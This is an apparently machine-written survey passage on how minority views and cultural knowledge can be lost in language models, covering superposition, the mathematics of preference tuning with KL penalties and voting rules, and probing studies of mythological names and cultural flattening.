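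These errors on new images are a more promising place to look for absorption than the theorem, because resemblance between classes matters here. The rare classes in the CIFAR10 experiment included dogs and trucks, and the frequent ones included cats and automobiles. If the network labeled most of the dogs as cats and most of the trucks as automobiles, that would be absorption in the strict sense. The overall error rate can't establish this, because it would be the same if the network had labeled those dogs and trucks as airplanes.

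### More features than dimensions

The theory of minority collapse assumes that the hidden state has at least as many dimensions as there are classes. But a language model's hidden state has only a few thousand dimensions, while a text may have any of a huge number of properties, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Researchers call these properties features, and they use the term *superposition* when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, trace the idea to a 2022 report by Elhage and colleagues, in which small networks learned to use superposition when each feature was rarely present.

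Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features must share a single number. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. If the network stores one and drops the other, it makes an error whenever the dropped feature is present, for an average of $p$ errors per text. It could instead store the first as +1 and the second as −1. It would then read both correctly unless they occur together, when they cancel and both appear absent. This causes two errors with probability $p^2$, for an average of $2p^2$. If each feature is present in 1 percent of texts, dropping one causes an average of 0.01 errors per text, and keeping both causes 0.0002.

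The same arithmetic works for features that differ in frequency. Suppose a frequent feature appears in 20 percent of texts and a rare one in 1 percent. The two can now also share one direction, in which case the network registers both as present whenever either is. In the table, "usually" means in 90 percent of cases.

| The two features | Keep one, drop the other | Opposite directions | Shared direction |
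|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 1%, independent | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.206 |
| 20% and 1%, the rare one usually with the frequent one | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.192 |
| Both 1%, usually together | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

Rarity alone is no reason to drop a feature. When the two are independent, keeping the rare one is cheaper as long as the *frequent* one is present in less than half of all texts, however rare the other is. Correlation changes this. If the rare feature usually comes with the frequent one, they keep canceling each other, and it becomes cheaper to drop the rare one. Complete sharing makes sense only for features that nearly always occur together, so they must also be about equally common. That would be mutual collapse again. (A more elaborate way of reading the number could do better in all three cases.)

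Dropping a feature can still result in absorption, because the features that usually occur with it remain. Suppose one feature represents land held in trust for the ancestors, and a much more common one represents decisions that involve the whole family. Texts about the trust usually have both. If the model drops the trust feature, only the family feature remains, and the model represents the text the same way as a text about getting the heirs' consent. This happens only if the minority view overlaps heavily with a common one and the model has too little capacity for all the features.

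### How correlation shapes the arrangement

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied correlated features on a more realistic scale. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words, and recorded which of them occurred in each passage of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained networks called autoencoders to compress each record into far fewer numbers, such as 200 or 800, and reconstruct it.

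Related words ended up with overlapping directions, and the overlap often helped. "December" added to the signal for "Christmas", so the network reconstructed "Christmas" better when both occurred. In a more extreme case, the network hardly reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, though, the reconstruction explained more than half of the variance in whether the word occurred, and the surrounding words improved the result in 81 percent of the passages that contained it. A negative bias kept the network from wrongly adding "Beatles" to similar passages that didn't contain it.

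Similarly, a model might recognize a minority view well among the words that usually surround it but miss it in an unfamiliar context. A tester who used only unfamiliar contexts would then wrongly conclude that the model had lost the view.

Prieto and colleagues also tested which words a linear decoder could recover from the version with 800 numbers. With a cutoff of half the variance, it recovered the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 required a nonlinear decoder. The remaining 5,405 of the 10,000 words presumably missed the cutoff with both decoders.

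The network could still recover all 4,595 words, so this split into 522 and 4,073 does not mean that the larger group merged into their neighbors. It does mean that linear probes are likely to underestimate how well a model represents rare features. In the example of two features and one number, a linear decoder explains at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a nonlinear decoder explains nearly all of it when they are rare.

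The words that the network reconstructed badly come closer to absorption. Even those with less than 30 percent of their variance explained still appeared among words with related meanings. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the network places such a word using directions it shares with correlated words, without enough capacity to represent the word itself. A minority view represented this way would still resemble related views but would lose what distinguishes it from them. However, this evidence consists of two-dimensional plots of autoencoders, which show groups of related words, such as medical or astronomical terms, but don't show a rare word turning into one particular common word. A direct test would feed the network a badly reconstructed word by itself and check whether a related common word comes out.

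Weight decay encourages this sharing too. Giving each of 10,000 words a direction of about unit length requires weights with a total squared length of about 10,000, while storing only the 800 strongest patterns of co-occurrence requires a total of 800. In the experiments, the clusters of related words were clear with 200 numbers and weaker with 800, but adding weight decay brought them back. With more room, the names of the months became nearly independent, while the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped. A larger model should therefore have less need to merge features, but rare features would be among the last to separate.

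### Why values are not classes

The theorems on minority collapse assume that every training example has one correct label, which excludes all others. Such labels work for sorting photographs of cats and dogs, but a person can hold several moral views at once, such as that land belongs to the ancestors and that all the heirs should agree before anyone sells it. A writer may also argue for one view, report a second and mock a third in the same text. A model can represent that text with several features active at once, so superposition describes this case better than a classifier with exclusive labels does.

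People also give different answers to the same question. The simplified model would give each example its own hidden state and fit every answer. A language model can't do that because identical preceding text produces identical hidden states, so it can only match the proportions of the different answers. The threshold $\sqrt{n_B}/N$ comes from the simplified model, which solves a different problem, so we can't use it to calculate how rare a view must be before a language model loses it.

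The amount of training also differs. Hong and Ling trained on their images for 2,000 passes, and Fang and colleagues for 350. Developers usually train language models on most of the pretraining text only once or a few times. Fine-tuning can repeat a smaller dataset more often, but repetition alone doesn't bring the model close to the solution in the theorem.

Shared content is probably the most important difference. The theorem leaves out everything opposing views on inherited land have in common. Superposition theory accounts for it only as correlation between features the researcher has defined, such as the presence of a word. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a moral outlook, so we can't yet calculate which of them a model would drop. The same gap affects the proposal in *Aligned but Flattened* that cultural fine-tuning has too few independent dimensions for marginal signals.

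Minority collapse is a more realistic worry for classifiers built on top of language models. Suppose a company trains one to assign posts to exactly one of ten dialects, using strong weight decay and many passes over a small set of examples. If five of the dialects are rare, the classifier may well stop distinguishing them from one another, even when the underlying language model represents each one distinctly.

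## Why preference tuning can remove minority answers

Preference tuning can make a minority answer disappear even when the tuning works as designed. Suppose a model starts out giving the minority's answer to the land question 40 percent of the time, and 30 percent of the annotators prefer that answer. If the penalty on change is weak, the model that best meets the usual training objective gives that answer about once in 7,000 attempts. This calculation fits language models better than the theory of minority collapse does because it deals directly with the probabilities of answers, but that also means it can't show whether the model still represents the view.

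### From votes to a reward

Developers show annotators two answers to the land question: the family may sell, or it may not because it only keeps the land in trust. Seventy percent prefer the first. To turn such votes into a reward, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ such that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

where the left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Only the gap between the scores matters. For a 70/30 split the gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. For 51/49 it is 0.04, and for 99/1 it is 4.6.

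When the reward is fitted to every vote, the gap reflects the exact split. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects first reduce the annotators' votes on each pair to a single majority label. A 51 percent majority then produces the same labels as a 99 percent one. On the land question, every label favors selling, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and no finite gap minimizes it. The size of the gap depends on regularization and on when training stops.

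### The penalty on change

In the next step, developers train the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the result of SFT. They look for the distribution of answers $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

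*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by differentiating. Adding a little probability to an answer changes the objective at the rate $r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)$. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would improve the result. It follows that

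$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

For the land question, the odds of "yes" against "no" are therefore the starting odds multiplied by $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. If the starting model outputs "yes" 60 percent of the time, its odds are 1.5. With $\beta=1$, the odds rise to 1.5 × 7/3 = 3.5, and the probability of "no", the minority answer, falls from 40 percent to 1/4.5, or 22 percent. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,784, so the odds rise to about 7,176 to one and the probability of "no" falls to 0.014 percent.

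This table gives the minority answer's share after tuning, for three starting models and the same 70/30 vote.

| Share before tuning | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 15.5% | 0.021% | 0 |
| 40% | 22.2% | 10.9% | 0.014% | 0 |
| 30% | 15.5% | 7.3% | 0.009% | 0 |

Of these combinations, only an even starting model with $\beta=1$ gives exactly 30 percent. The last row is the most awkward for the method because the starting model already matches the survey, yet tuning it with a perfectly accurate reward cuts the minority's share in half. This happens because the same majority counts twice, in the starting model and again in the reward.

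*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that, with a KL penalty, the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the starting model allows. The paper describes this as avoiding collapse, which is true in a formal sense, but the probability can still be very small. At 0.014 percent, if a thousand users each asked the land question once, most likely none of them would see the minority answer.

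The KL penalty does little to protect minority answers because of its direction. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, notes that this form of KL divergence penalizes a model for writing things the starting model would rarely write, but not for leaving out valid alternatives. In the 60/40 example, dropping the minority answer raises the average reward by 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34, while the penalty is $\beta\ln(1/0.6)$, or $0.51\beta$. The penalty outweighs the gain at $\beta=1$, but is only 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes.

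DPO has the same optimum. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that DPO solves the formula above for the reward and substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry model. The paper adds that DPO's penalty is only implicit and doesn't restrain the model during training, which makes overfitting easier. If each pair has one label and the same answer always wins, DPO has no finite stopping point either.

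### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case *preference collapse*, in which the tuned model virtually ignores minority preferences. They stress that this collapse can happen even when the reward matches the annotators' preferences perfectly, so better annotation would not be enough. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with other standard measures of distance does not remove the starting model's influence. Stopping training early helps somewhat, but the model is still moving toward a biased target.

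Their remedy is a different regularizer. They ask which function $R(\pi)$, added to the reward, makes the optimum equal to $e^{r(y)}/\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}$, the distribution that the reward itself implies. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the condition

$$R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)=-\log\pi+\text{constant}$$

The solution is $R(\pi)=-\log\pi$, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy of the answers, so training balances reward against variety at a fixed rate. This method, called *preference matching*, gives the minority answer a probability of exactly 30 percent on the land question, regardless of the starting model. It is equivalent to using a KL penalty with $\beta=1$ and a starting model that assigns every answer equal probability.

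For a language model, though, "all answers" means all strings of tokens. OPT-1.3B, one of the two models they tested, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Plain preference matching made the model's text unreadable, with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore used a conditional version. It applies the entropy term only to responses to which the starting model assigns a high enough probability, and keeps the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

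The tuned model and the reward model each divide probability between two responses to the same prompt. The conditional version reduced the divergence between these splits from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT-1.3B. This is a better match with the reward model, but it doesn't show that minority views came back. In the Llama comparison, the entropy of the output fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

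A large difference in probability between two responses is also weak evidence that a model favors one view over another. Xiao and colleagues generated random pairs of responses and found that the starting model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability. They take this as evidence that preference collapse occurs in practice, and they suspect that differences in length are part of the cause, since a text's probability shrinks with every token. But the two responses may express the same view, and the probability of a view is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings.

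Preference matching can still underrepresent minority answers. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer "yes" and 30 percent prefer "no", but "yes" has three equally good wordings and "no" has one. Matching gives the four responses weights of 7, 7, 7 and 3, so "no" gets 12.5 percent instead of 30. The reward itself can also depend on how many similar responses the developers happened to sample. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a proof of this and a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many similar alternatives, though someone still has to decide which responses count as similar.

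### What the formula leaves open

The formula for $\pi^*$ contains output probabilities and rewards but no hidden states, so a model could reach the optimum with or without keeping a distinct representation of the trust view.

The optimum also applies to each prompt separately. Annotators who favor selling may still prefer an accurate account of the trust view when the prompt asks for the case against a sale. A perfectly tuned model could therefore answer "yes" almost every time but still explain the minority's reason on request, which is output suppression. Real models use the same weights for every prompt, so tuning on one question may affect answers to others. Only experiments that track values through training can measure how much.

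With only two possible answers, the calculation also can't distinguish absorption from simple loss, because any share the minority answer loses must go to the other answer.

### When one reward has to serve everyone

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that when annotators disagree, a reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, a score based on a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another candidate answer.

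Suppose the annotators now choose among "yes", "only if all the heirs agree" and "no, the land is a trust".

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Yes | Heirs | Trust |
| 30% | Heirs | Yes | Trust |
| 30% | Trust | Heirs | Yes |

"Heirs" beats "yes" by 60 to 40 and "trust" by 70 to 30, so its Borda count, or average win rate, is 0.65. The counts for "yes" and "trust" are 0.55 and 0.30. If developers compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are about 0.99 for "heirs", 0.71 for "yes" and 0 for "trust". If the model starts with equal probability on each answer, tuning with $\beta=1$ changes the probabilities to 47.1 percent for "heirs", 35.5 percent for "yes" and 17.4 percent for "trust". With $\beta=0.1$, "heirs" gets 94 percent and "trust" gets 0.005 percent.

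Preference matching would produce the same figures as $\beta=1$, so even this method gives the trust view 17 percent when 30 percent of annotators rank it first. This is because the method matches the reward model, and no single set of scores can reproduce all of these annotators' choices.

The heirs' proviso replaces the minority's answer, which is similar but less common. This can happen even if the model has not confused the two, although it looks like absorption from the outside. The proviso wins because nobody ranks it last, and as Halpern and colleagues note in their survey, the Borda rule favors widely acceptable answers over ones that divide people.

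Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, with mostly high-income customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students, so tuning teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and minus 1 point to each of the others. If 20 percent have low incomes, mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 points on average, but it loses 80 percent of the comparisons.

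There is a proof that no method can always recover the average value of an answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average value if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers. Ignoring the intensity of preferences isn't always bad, because a method that counted it fully could let the people with the most extreme preferences decide.

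They propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer, which makes disagreement visible. They tested this on comparisons that annotators had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness. One version of the method attributed 89 and 77 percent of the variation in scores to the responses themselves when trained on only one kind of comparison, but 53 percent when trained on both. They also used the distributions to avoid answers with low worst-case scores, which reduced the rate of preferring harmful "jailbroken" responses from 25 to 13 percent in the best version. This use could hurt minority views, because an answer that some annotators strongly dislike would score even lower than before.

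### The impossibility result in MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a lower bound on how badly one reward must fit a group. If $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the shared reward and $\phi_u$ for those of the reward that would suit group $u$, then

$$\lVert\phi-\phi_u\rVert\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ limits the size of the features the reward uses. With equal $\epsilon$, the bound for a group with 30 percent of the feedback is more than twice the bound for a group with 70 percent. A second theorem turns this into a minimum loss that the group suffers from the tuned model.

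This impossibility result shows only that a single reward can't match several different ones, a limit that applies to the majority's reward too. It leaves open whether any particular minority answer drops in the ranking.

Their experiments show more directly how quickly a shared reward can stop matching a group's preferences. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and varied the groups' sizes. With equal groups, the reward model predicted one group's choices with 70 percent accuracy. When the other group was twice as large, this fell to 49 percent, no better than guessing, and at ten to one it was 42 percent. Accuracy for the larger group stayed between 72 and 73 percent in all the unequal mixtures. Most of the drop had therefore occurred by a ratio of two to one, which is close to the 70/30 split in the land example.

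The proposed method first sorts users into groups by assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting the reward models and repeating. It then tunes the language model for whichever group it currently serves worst. In one test with Tulu2-7B, the minority group preferred the tuned model's answers to the untuned model's 60 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent after tuning on a single reward model fitted to majority and minority data at a ratio of ten to one. The majority group's rate was also slightly higher, at 57.5 percent compared with 55.1. The test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

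These results may not carry over to moral disagreements. In a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a short positive review satisfies both. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), a later attempt to keep group preferences separate, uses simulated raters who differ only about the length and style of responses.

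On the land question, suppose each group values its own answer at 1 and the other's at 0. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy for the worse-off group gives each answer half the time, whatever the groups' sizes. If both groups value a third answer, the heirs' proviso, at 0.6, the best policy always gives that answer, and both original answers disappear. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly warns that a method that takes diversity into account may still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

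Methods that don't use a reward score can also remove minority answers. Nash learning from human feedback, which the survey by Halpern and colleagues also covers, looks for a distribution of answers that no other distribution beats in a vote. When one answer beats every other by a majority, the unregularized method gives it all the probability. In the example with three answers, that answer is again the heirs' proviso.

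### Several rewards instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose learning a small set of weighted reward functions. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The original two answers need only two functions, one with weight 0.7 that prefers "yes" and one with weight 0.3 that prefers "no". Developers then tune a separate model on each function. The system can pick a model at random for each request, show every model's answer, or let the user choose. These options roughly correspond to distributional, Overton and steerable pluralism, respectively.

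The method needs the share of votes for each pair but not the annotators' identities, and the number of functions depends on the accuracy required, not the number of annotators. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues add one function at a time and fit each to the remaining error. In four datasets, two to four functions based on Llama-3-8B matched the votes better than any single function that picks a winner for each pair. This comparison is limited because a single Bradley–Terry reward also expresses degrees of preference and could fit a 70/30 split exactly. With several functions, however, each can be used to train a separate model, so maximizing the reward no longer forces everyone into one ranking.

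They also prove that developers can remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much calibration. This is meant to protect against extreme positions, but it could also remove a small minority whose views are unusual on most questions.

A further limitation, which they acknowledge, is that matching every pair doesn't guarantee the right shares when there are more than two options. The land question shows how serious this can be. Imagine a different population:

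| Share of annotators | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | Heirs | Trust |
| 30% | Yes | Trust | Heirs |
| 30% | Heirs | Yes | Trust |
| 30% | Heirs | Trust | Yes |

The comparisons come out the same as in the earlier population, with "heirs" beating "yes" by 60 to 40 and both beating "trust" by 70 to 30, but here nobody puts "trust" first. A perfectly calibrated set of rewards could therefore include no reward that leads a model to answer "trust", even if 30 percent of the annotators hold that view. Developers would need richer data, such as full rankings or each annotator's favorite among several answers.

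### Whether answers should follow opinion

All these methods assume that a model should reflect the spread of preferences in some way. Xiao and colleagues limit preference matching to questions that have no single correct answer. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues doubt that calibration is always appropriate for highly contested or sensitive issues, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They add that a seemingly neutral answer can still be framed in a biased way, and that refusing too often makes a model less useful.

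*Position* (2026), which also criticizes single-reward tuning, argues that developers should first set a non-negotiable floor, and accepts that this would rule out a vast array of preferences that people actually have. Under such a policy, a minority answer may be missing by design rather than as a side effect of the mathematics. The calculation with $\beta$ doesn't distinguish these cases, and it would remove a harmless minority answer as readily as a harmful one.

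Another response is to stop combining people's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a model whose annotators favor direct answers over nuanced ones by 60 to 40. A shared reward makes the model direct with everyone, while a personalized one could give each user the preferred style. This works well for style, but Halpern and colleagues caution in their survey that personalizing opinions risks reinforcing what users already think. A personalized assistant would tell the 30 percent that the land is a trust, and the other 70 percent might never see the argument.

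## How cultures are represented inside models

The mathematics of preference tuning predicts how often a model gives an answer, but not whether its hidden states still contain the alternatives. Several groups have looked for them in open models of up to about 34 billion parameters. They tested cultures because gods, foods and customs have names that researchers can check. Most found that models encode cultural differences but often fail to express them. The groups disagree about where this failure occurs, and only a few of their results show models replacing one culture with a particular neighboring culture.

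### Gods in eighteen models

Chelombitko and colleagues based their study of mythology on an index of motifs that folklorists use to compare traditions. They picked 27 roles, such as sun god, household spirit and thief of fire, and listed one name for each role in ten traditions: Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian.

The linear probe predicted which of ten cultures a name came from, using the model's hidden states averaged over the name's tokens. Each name appeared in a sentence like "Tonttu embodies the role of household spirit", which never mentions the culture (Finnish, in this case). At the best layer, accuracy averaged 0.79 across the 18 models. Chance is 0.10, but a classifier that used only short sequences of letters in the names reached 0.60, because spelling can indicate the culture, as with the Japanese name "Zashiki-warashi".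 The models therefore contributed about 0.19 beyond what spelling reveals. Seventeen of the 18 probes beat the letter classifier by a statistically significant margin.

To test output, they asked each model for the name in five wordings and counted an item as correct if at least three answers contained the name. They also ran a multiple-choice test whose ten options were the names for the same role, one from each of the ten traditions.

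| Test | What the model receives | What has to come out | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Name | Culture | 0.79 | 0.61–0.88 |
| Multiple choice | Culture, role and ten names | Name | 0.67 | 0.20–0.96 |
| Free answer | Culture and role | Name | 0.26 | 0.09–0.43 |

Combining the probe with the free answers gives the four-way classification described earlier. The largest category in every model was "DecodingSuppressed", in which the probe succeeds and the free answer is wrong. It contained 51 to 76 percent of the items, with an average of 65 percent. Both tests failed on 18 percent of items on average, and both succeeded on 5 to 24 percent, depending on the model. The remaining category, in which only the free answer is right, never exceeded 6 percent. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that models represent the cultures distinctly but lose the distinction at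 the readout.

The first half of this conclusion has better evidence than the second. As the table shows, the probe identifies the country from a name, whereas the free answer requires the model to produce the name from the country and role. A person may likewise recognize "Tonttu" as Finnish but be unable to recall the name unprompted. The hidden states that the probe classified also come from a different prompt than the wrong answer, one that already contained the name. Because the name comes before the role in that prompt's sentence, those states can't reflect the role. So the probe shows that a model associates "Tonttu" with Finland, but not that the name was anywhere in the hidden states when a user asked for a Finnish household spirit.

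The multiple-choice test does go from culture to name, and accuracy still falls from 0.67 to 0.26 when the options are removed, so the format explains much of the gap. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which accepts only one name per role. The listed answer for the Chinese goddess of love is Yue Lao, the Old Man under the Moon, so a model that names an actual goddess gets no credit. In the multiple-choice test, the other options all come from other traditions, so there is never a second defensible Chinese answer. The rest of the drop could come from a failure to retrieve the name at any layer, not just at the readout.

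The Gemma 4 models pose a further difficulty. For the 31-billion-parameter version, the probe's accuracy reached only 0.69, but the model picked the right name 95 percent of the time and wrote it in 43 percent of free answers, the best such score in the study. The probe evidently missed much of the information this model encodes. Adding the last quarter of the training examples still raised the probe's accuracy from 0.62 to 0.69. A weak probe moves items out of "DecodingSuppressed", so the size of that category depends on the probe as well as on the model.

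Two more experiments tested where in the model's layers the failure occurs. One used the logit lens, which applies the readout to hidden states from intermediate layers. The first piece of the right name became the top candidate for at least 5 percent of items only in the last 12 percent of layers. The other used activation patching, which replaces the hidden state from a prompt about one culture with the hidden state from a prompt about another. This changed the preferred name most often at a median depth of 89 percent. Chelombitko and colleagues take the agreement between these depths as causal evidence that the failure occurs late. But replacing the whole hidden state near the last layer inserts an almost finished answer, so it would change the output wherever the failure had occurred.

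### What the wrong names were

According to the study's abstract, names from less common traditions collapse onto those of dominant ones, which would be close to absorption. But according to its introduction, wrong answers tend to be refusals, hedges or incorrect names from the right tradition. When a model got an item wrong in all five wordings, the five answers began with the same word only 1.1 percent of the time. If models were replacing every unfamiliar sky god with "Zeus", the answers should agree far more often.

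The 1.1 percent probably understates the agreement. About 19 percent of all answers counted as correct, but only 7 percent began with the right name, so answers that give the same name can begin differently. Four identical answers out of five would also count as disagreement.

Roman mythology is the exception, because its errors show the kind of pattern absorption would produce. In the multiple-choice test, 49 percent of the wrong answers on Roman items were the Greek name for the same role, compared with about 11 percent if errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong options.

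The average model got about 11 of the 27 Roman items wrong, and in about five of those it gave the Greek name. Duplicate names in the dataset could account for at most two of the five. The dataset lists the same name for both traditions for the flood (Deucalion) and the theft of fire (Prometheus), so a "Greek" answer there may not be a mistake.

Absorption also requires the reverse mistake to be less common. Models gave the Greek name for about 20 percent of Roman items. They got 27 percent of the Greek items wrong, so the two mistakes would be equally common only if models gave the Roman name in nearly three-quarters of those errors. An asymmetry is therefore plausible, but the error rates alone don't prove it.

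Accuracy in this test did not simply follow how well known a tradition is in the West. It was higher for Japanese (0.78) and Indian (0.74) names than for Greek ones (0.73), while Roman names (0.59) were next to last, just ahead of Finnish ones (0.58). Roman gods are well known, but accuracy on their names seems to be low because each has a famous Greek counterpart.

### The language of the question

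Chelombitko and colleagues also asked for the names in a living language associated with each tradition, such as Finnish or Modern Greek. Scores were 24 points higher in English for Greek names and 18 points higher for Egyptian ones. Finnish and Chinese names scored slightly higher in their own languages, by 6 and 7 points, although the Mesopotamian control, which used English both times, also differed by 4 points.

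Which items failed depended partly on the language of the question. Success on an item correlated at 0.57 between two wordings in the same language and at 0.29 between wordings in different languages. Counting an item as recovered if either language produced it raised accuracy from 0.26 to 0.34. In 12 models, five English and five native-language questions together also beat ten English questions, so the gain did not come only from asking more often. So some names that seem lost in English are available in another language, which is evidence against erasure.

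In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence inside Gemma 2 2B, a small model. They traced which internal features contributed to each answer and how strongly, then measured how much these paths overlapped between two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was between 0.15 and 0.56 when they changed the country but kept the questions in American English, and 0.03 or less when they kept the country but switched from English to Korean, Spanish or Chinese.

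Some of this difference is unavoidable, because different languages use different tokens and the features that process those tokens count as part of the path. The results for North and South Korea are harder to explain. The paths for questions about the two countries overlapped by 0.44 to 0.57 in English, Spanish and Chinese, but by only 0.04 to 0.10 in Korean, and Cho and colleagues leave the cause open. With only 50 questions, the low overlap in Korean may have little to do with culture, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the model merged two neighbors that share a language.

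### A score for cultural flattening

If one culture stands in for another inside a model, the content the model associates with the two should overlap. Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this overlap in *Entangled in Representations*. The original version of the paper introduces a method, CultureScope, and tests it on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The model first answers a question about everyday life in a country. The researchers add up the hidden states of the nouns and verbs in its answer and insert the sum at a placeholder in a second prompt, which asks the same model to list cultural knowledge. They keep the items that are similar enough to the original question. Repeating this for all of a country's questions produces a list of items, each with a weight that rises with its relevance and frequency. The weights for each country add up to one. The flattening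 score from country $t$ to country $s$ is then

$$F(t\to s)=\sum_{k\in K_t\cap K_s,\;k\notin U}\sigma_t(k)$$

where $K_t$ and $K_s$ are the two countries' lists, $\sigma_t(k)$ is the weight of item $k$ for country $t$, and $U$ contains the items that appear on every country's list.

Suppose Algeria's list contains couscous (0.4), Ramadan (0.3), football (0.2) and raï music (0.1), and football is on every list. If Iran's list also contains Ramadan, with a weight of 0.1, but neither couscous nor raï, the score from Algeria to Iran is 0.3 and the score from Iran to Algeria is 0.1. Yu and colleagues interpret such an asymmetry as a sign that the model may represent Algeria through Iran.

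But the model has made no mistake in this example. People in both countries observe Ramadan, and the score does not distinguish correct overlap from confusion. The score also depends on the length of the lists. If a model produces a thousand items for the United States and fifty for Algeria, many of the fifty will appear among the thousand by chance, and the United States will look like a source of flattening. A better score would subtract the overlap that experts on the two countries consider real.

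With Llama 3.1 8B, countries in the same region tended to overlap in both directions, while Iran, the United States and China appeared most often as sources. Assam and Indonesia had low scores throughout. Yu and colleagues infer that flattening affects the least documented cultures less because the model has too little information about them to confuse them with others. But they also cite Algeria and Ethiopia as less documented cultures that the model may represent through others, so the scores don't all support that inference.

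The multiple-choice test is easier to interpret. Each question had four options: the right answer, the answer for a country in the same region, and two answers from other regions. If models absorb a culture into a neighbor, they should pick the neighbor's answer more often than either answer from another region. A country counts as "less documented" if its main language has few digital resources.

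| Model | Countries | Right answer | Neighbor's answer | Each unrelated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Moderately documented | 45% | 21% | 16% |
| | Less documented | 37% | 19% | 21% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Moderately documented | 37% | 20% | 15% |
| | Less documented | 30% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Moderately documented | 47% | 19% | 15% |
| | Less documented | 36% | 21% | 18% |

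For moderately documented countries, the neighbor's answer has an advantage of 4 or 5 points. For less documented countries, the models get more questions wrong, but the advantage shrinks to 3 points in Qwen, disappears in Aya and turns slightly negative in Llama. Sparse documentation seems to produce errors of all kinds here without strengthening the pull toward a neighbor's answer. However, the regions are so broad that Algeria's neighbor could be Ethiopia, whose customs do not especially resemble Algeria's. A closer match, such as Morocco or Tunisia, might have attracted more of the errors.

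In a parallel test, one of the wrong options came from a country with a well-documented language. When the question was about a less documented country, the models chose that option 1 to 4 points more often than each other wrong option. When Llama answered incorrectly, its attention at the last token was also higher for options from countries with well-documented languages. These effects suggest a mild preference for familiar countries, whether or not they resemble the one in the question.

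### Following the answer through the layers

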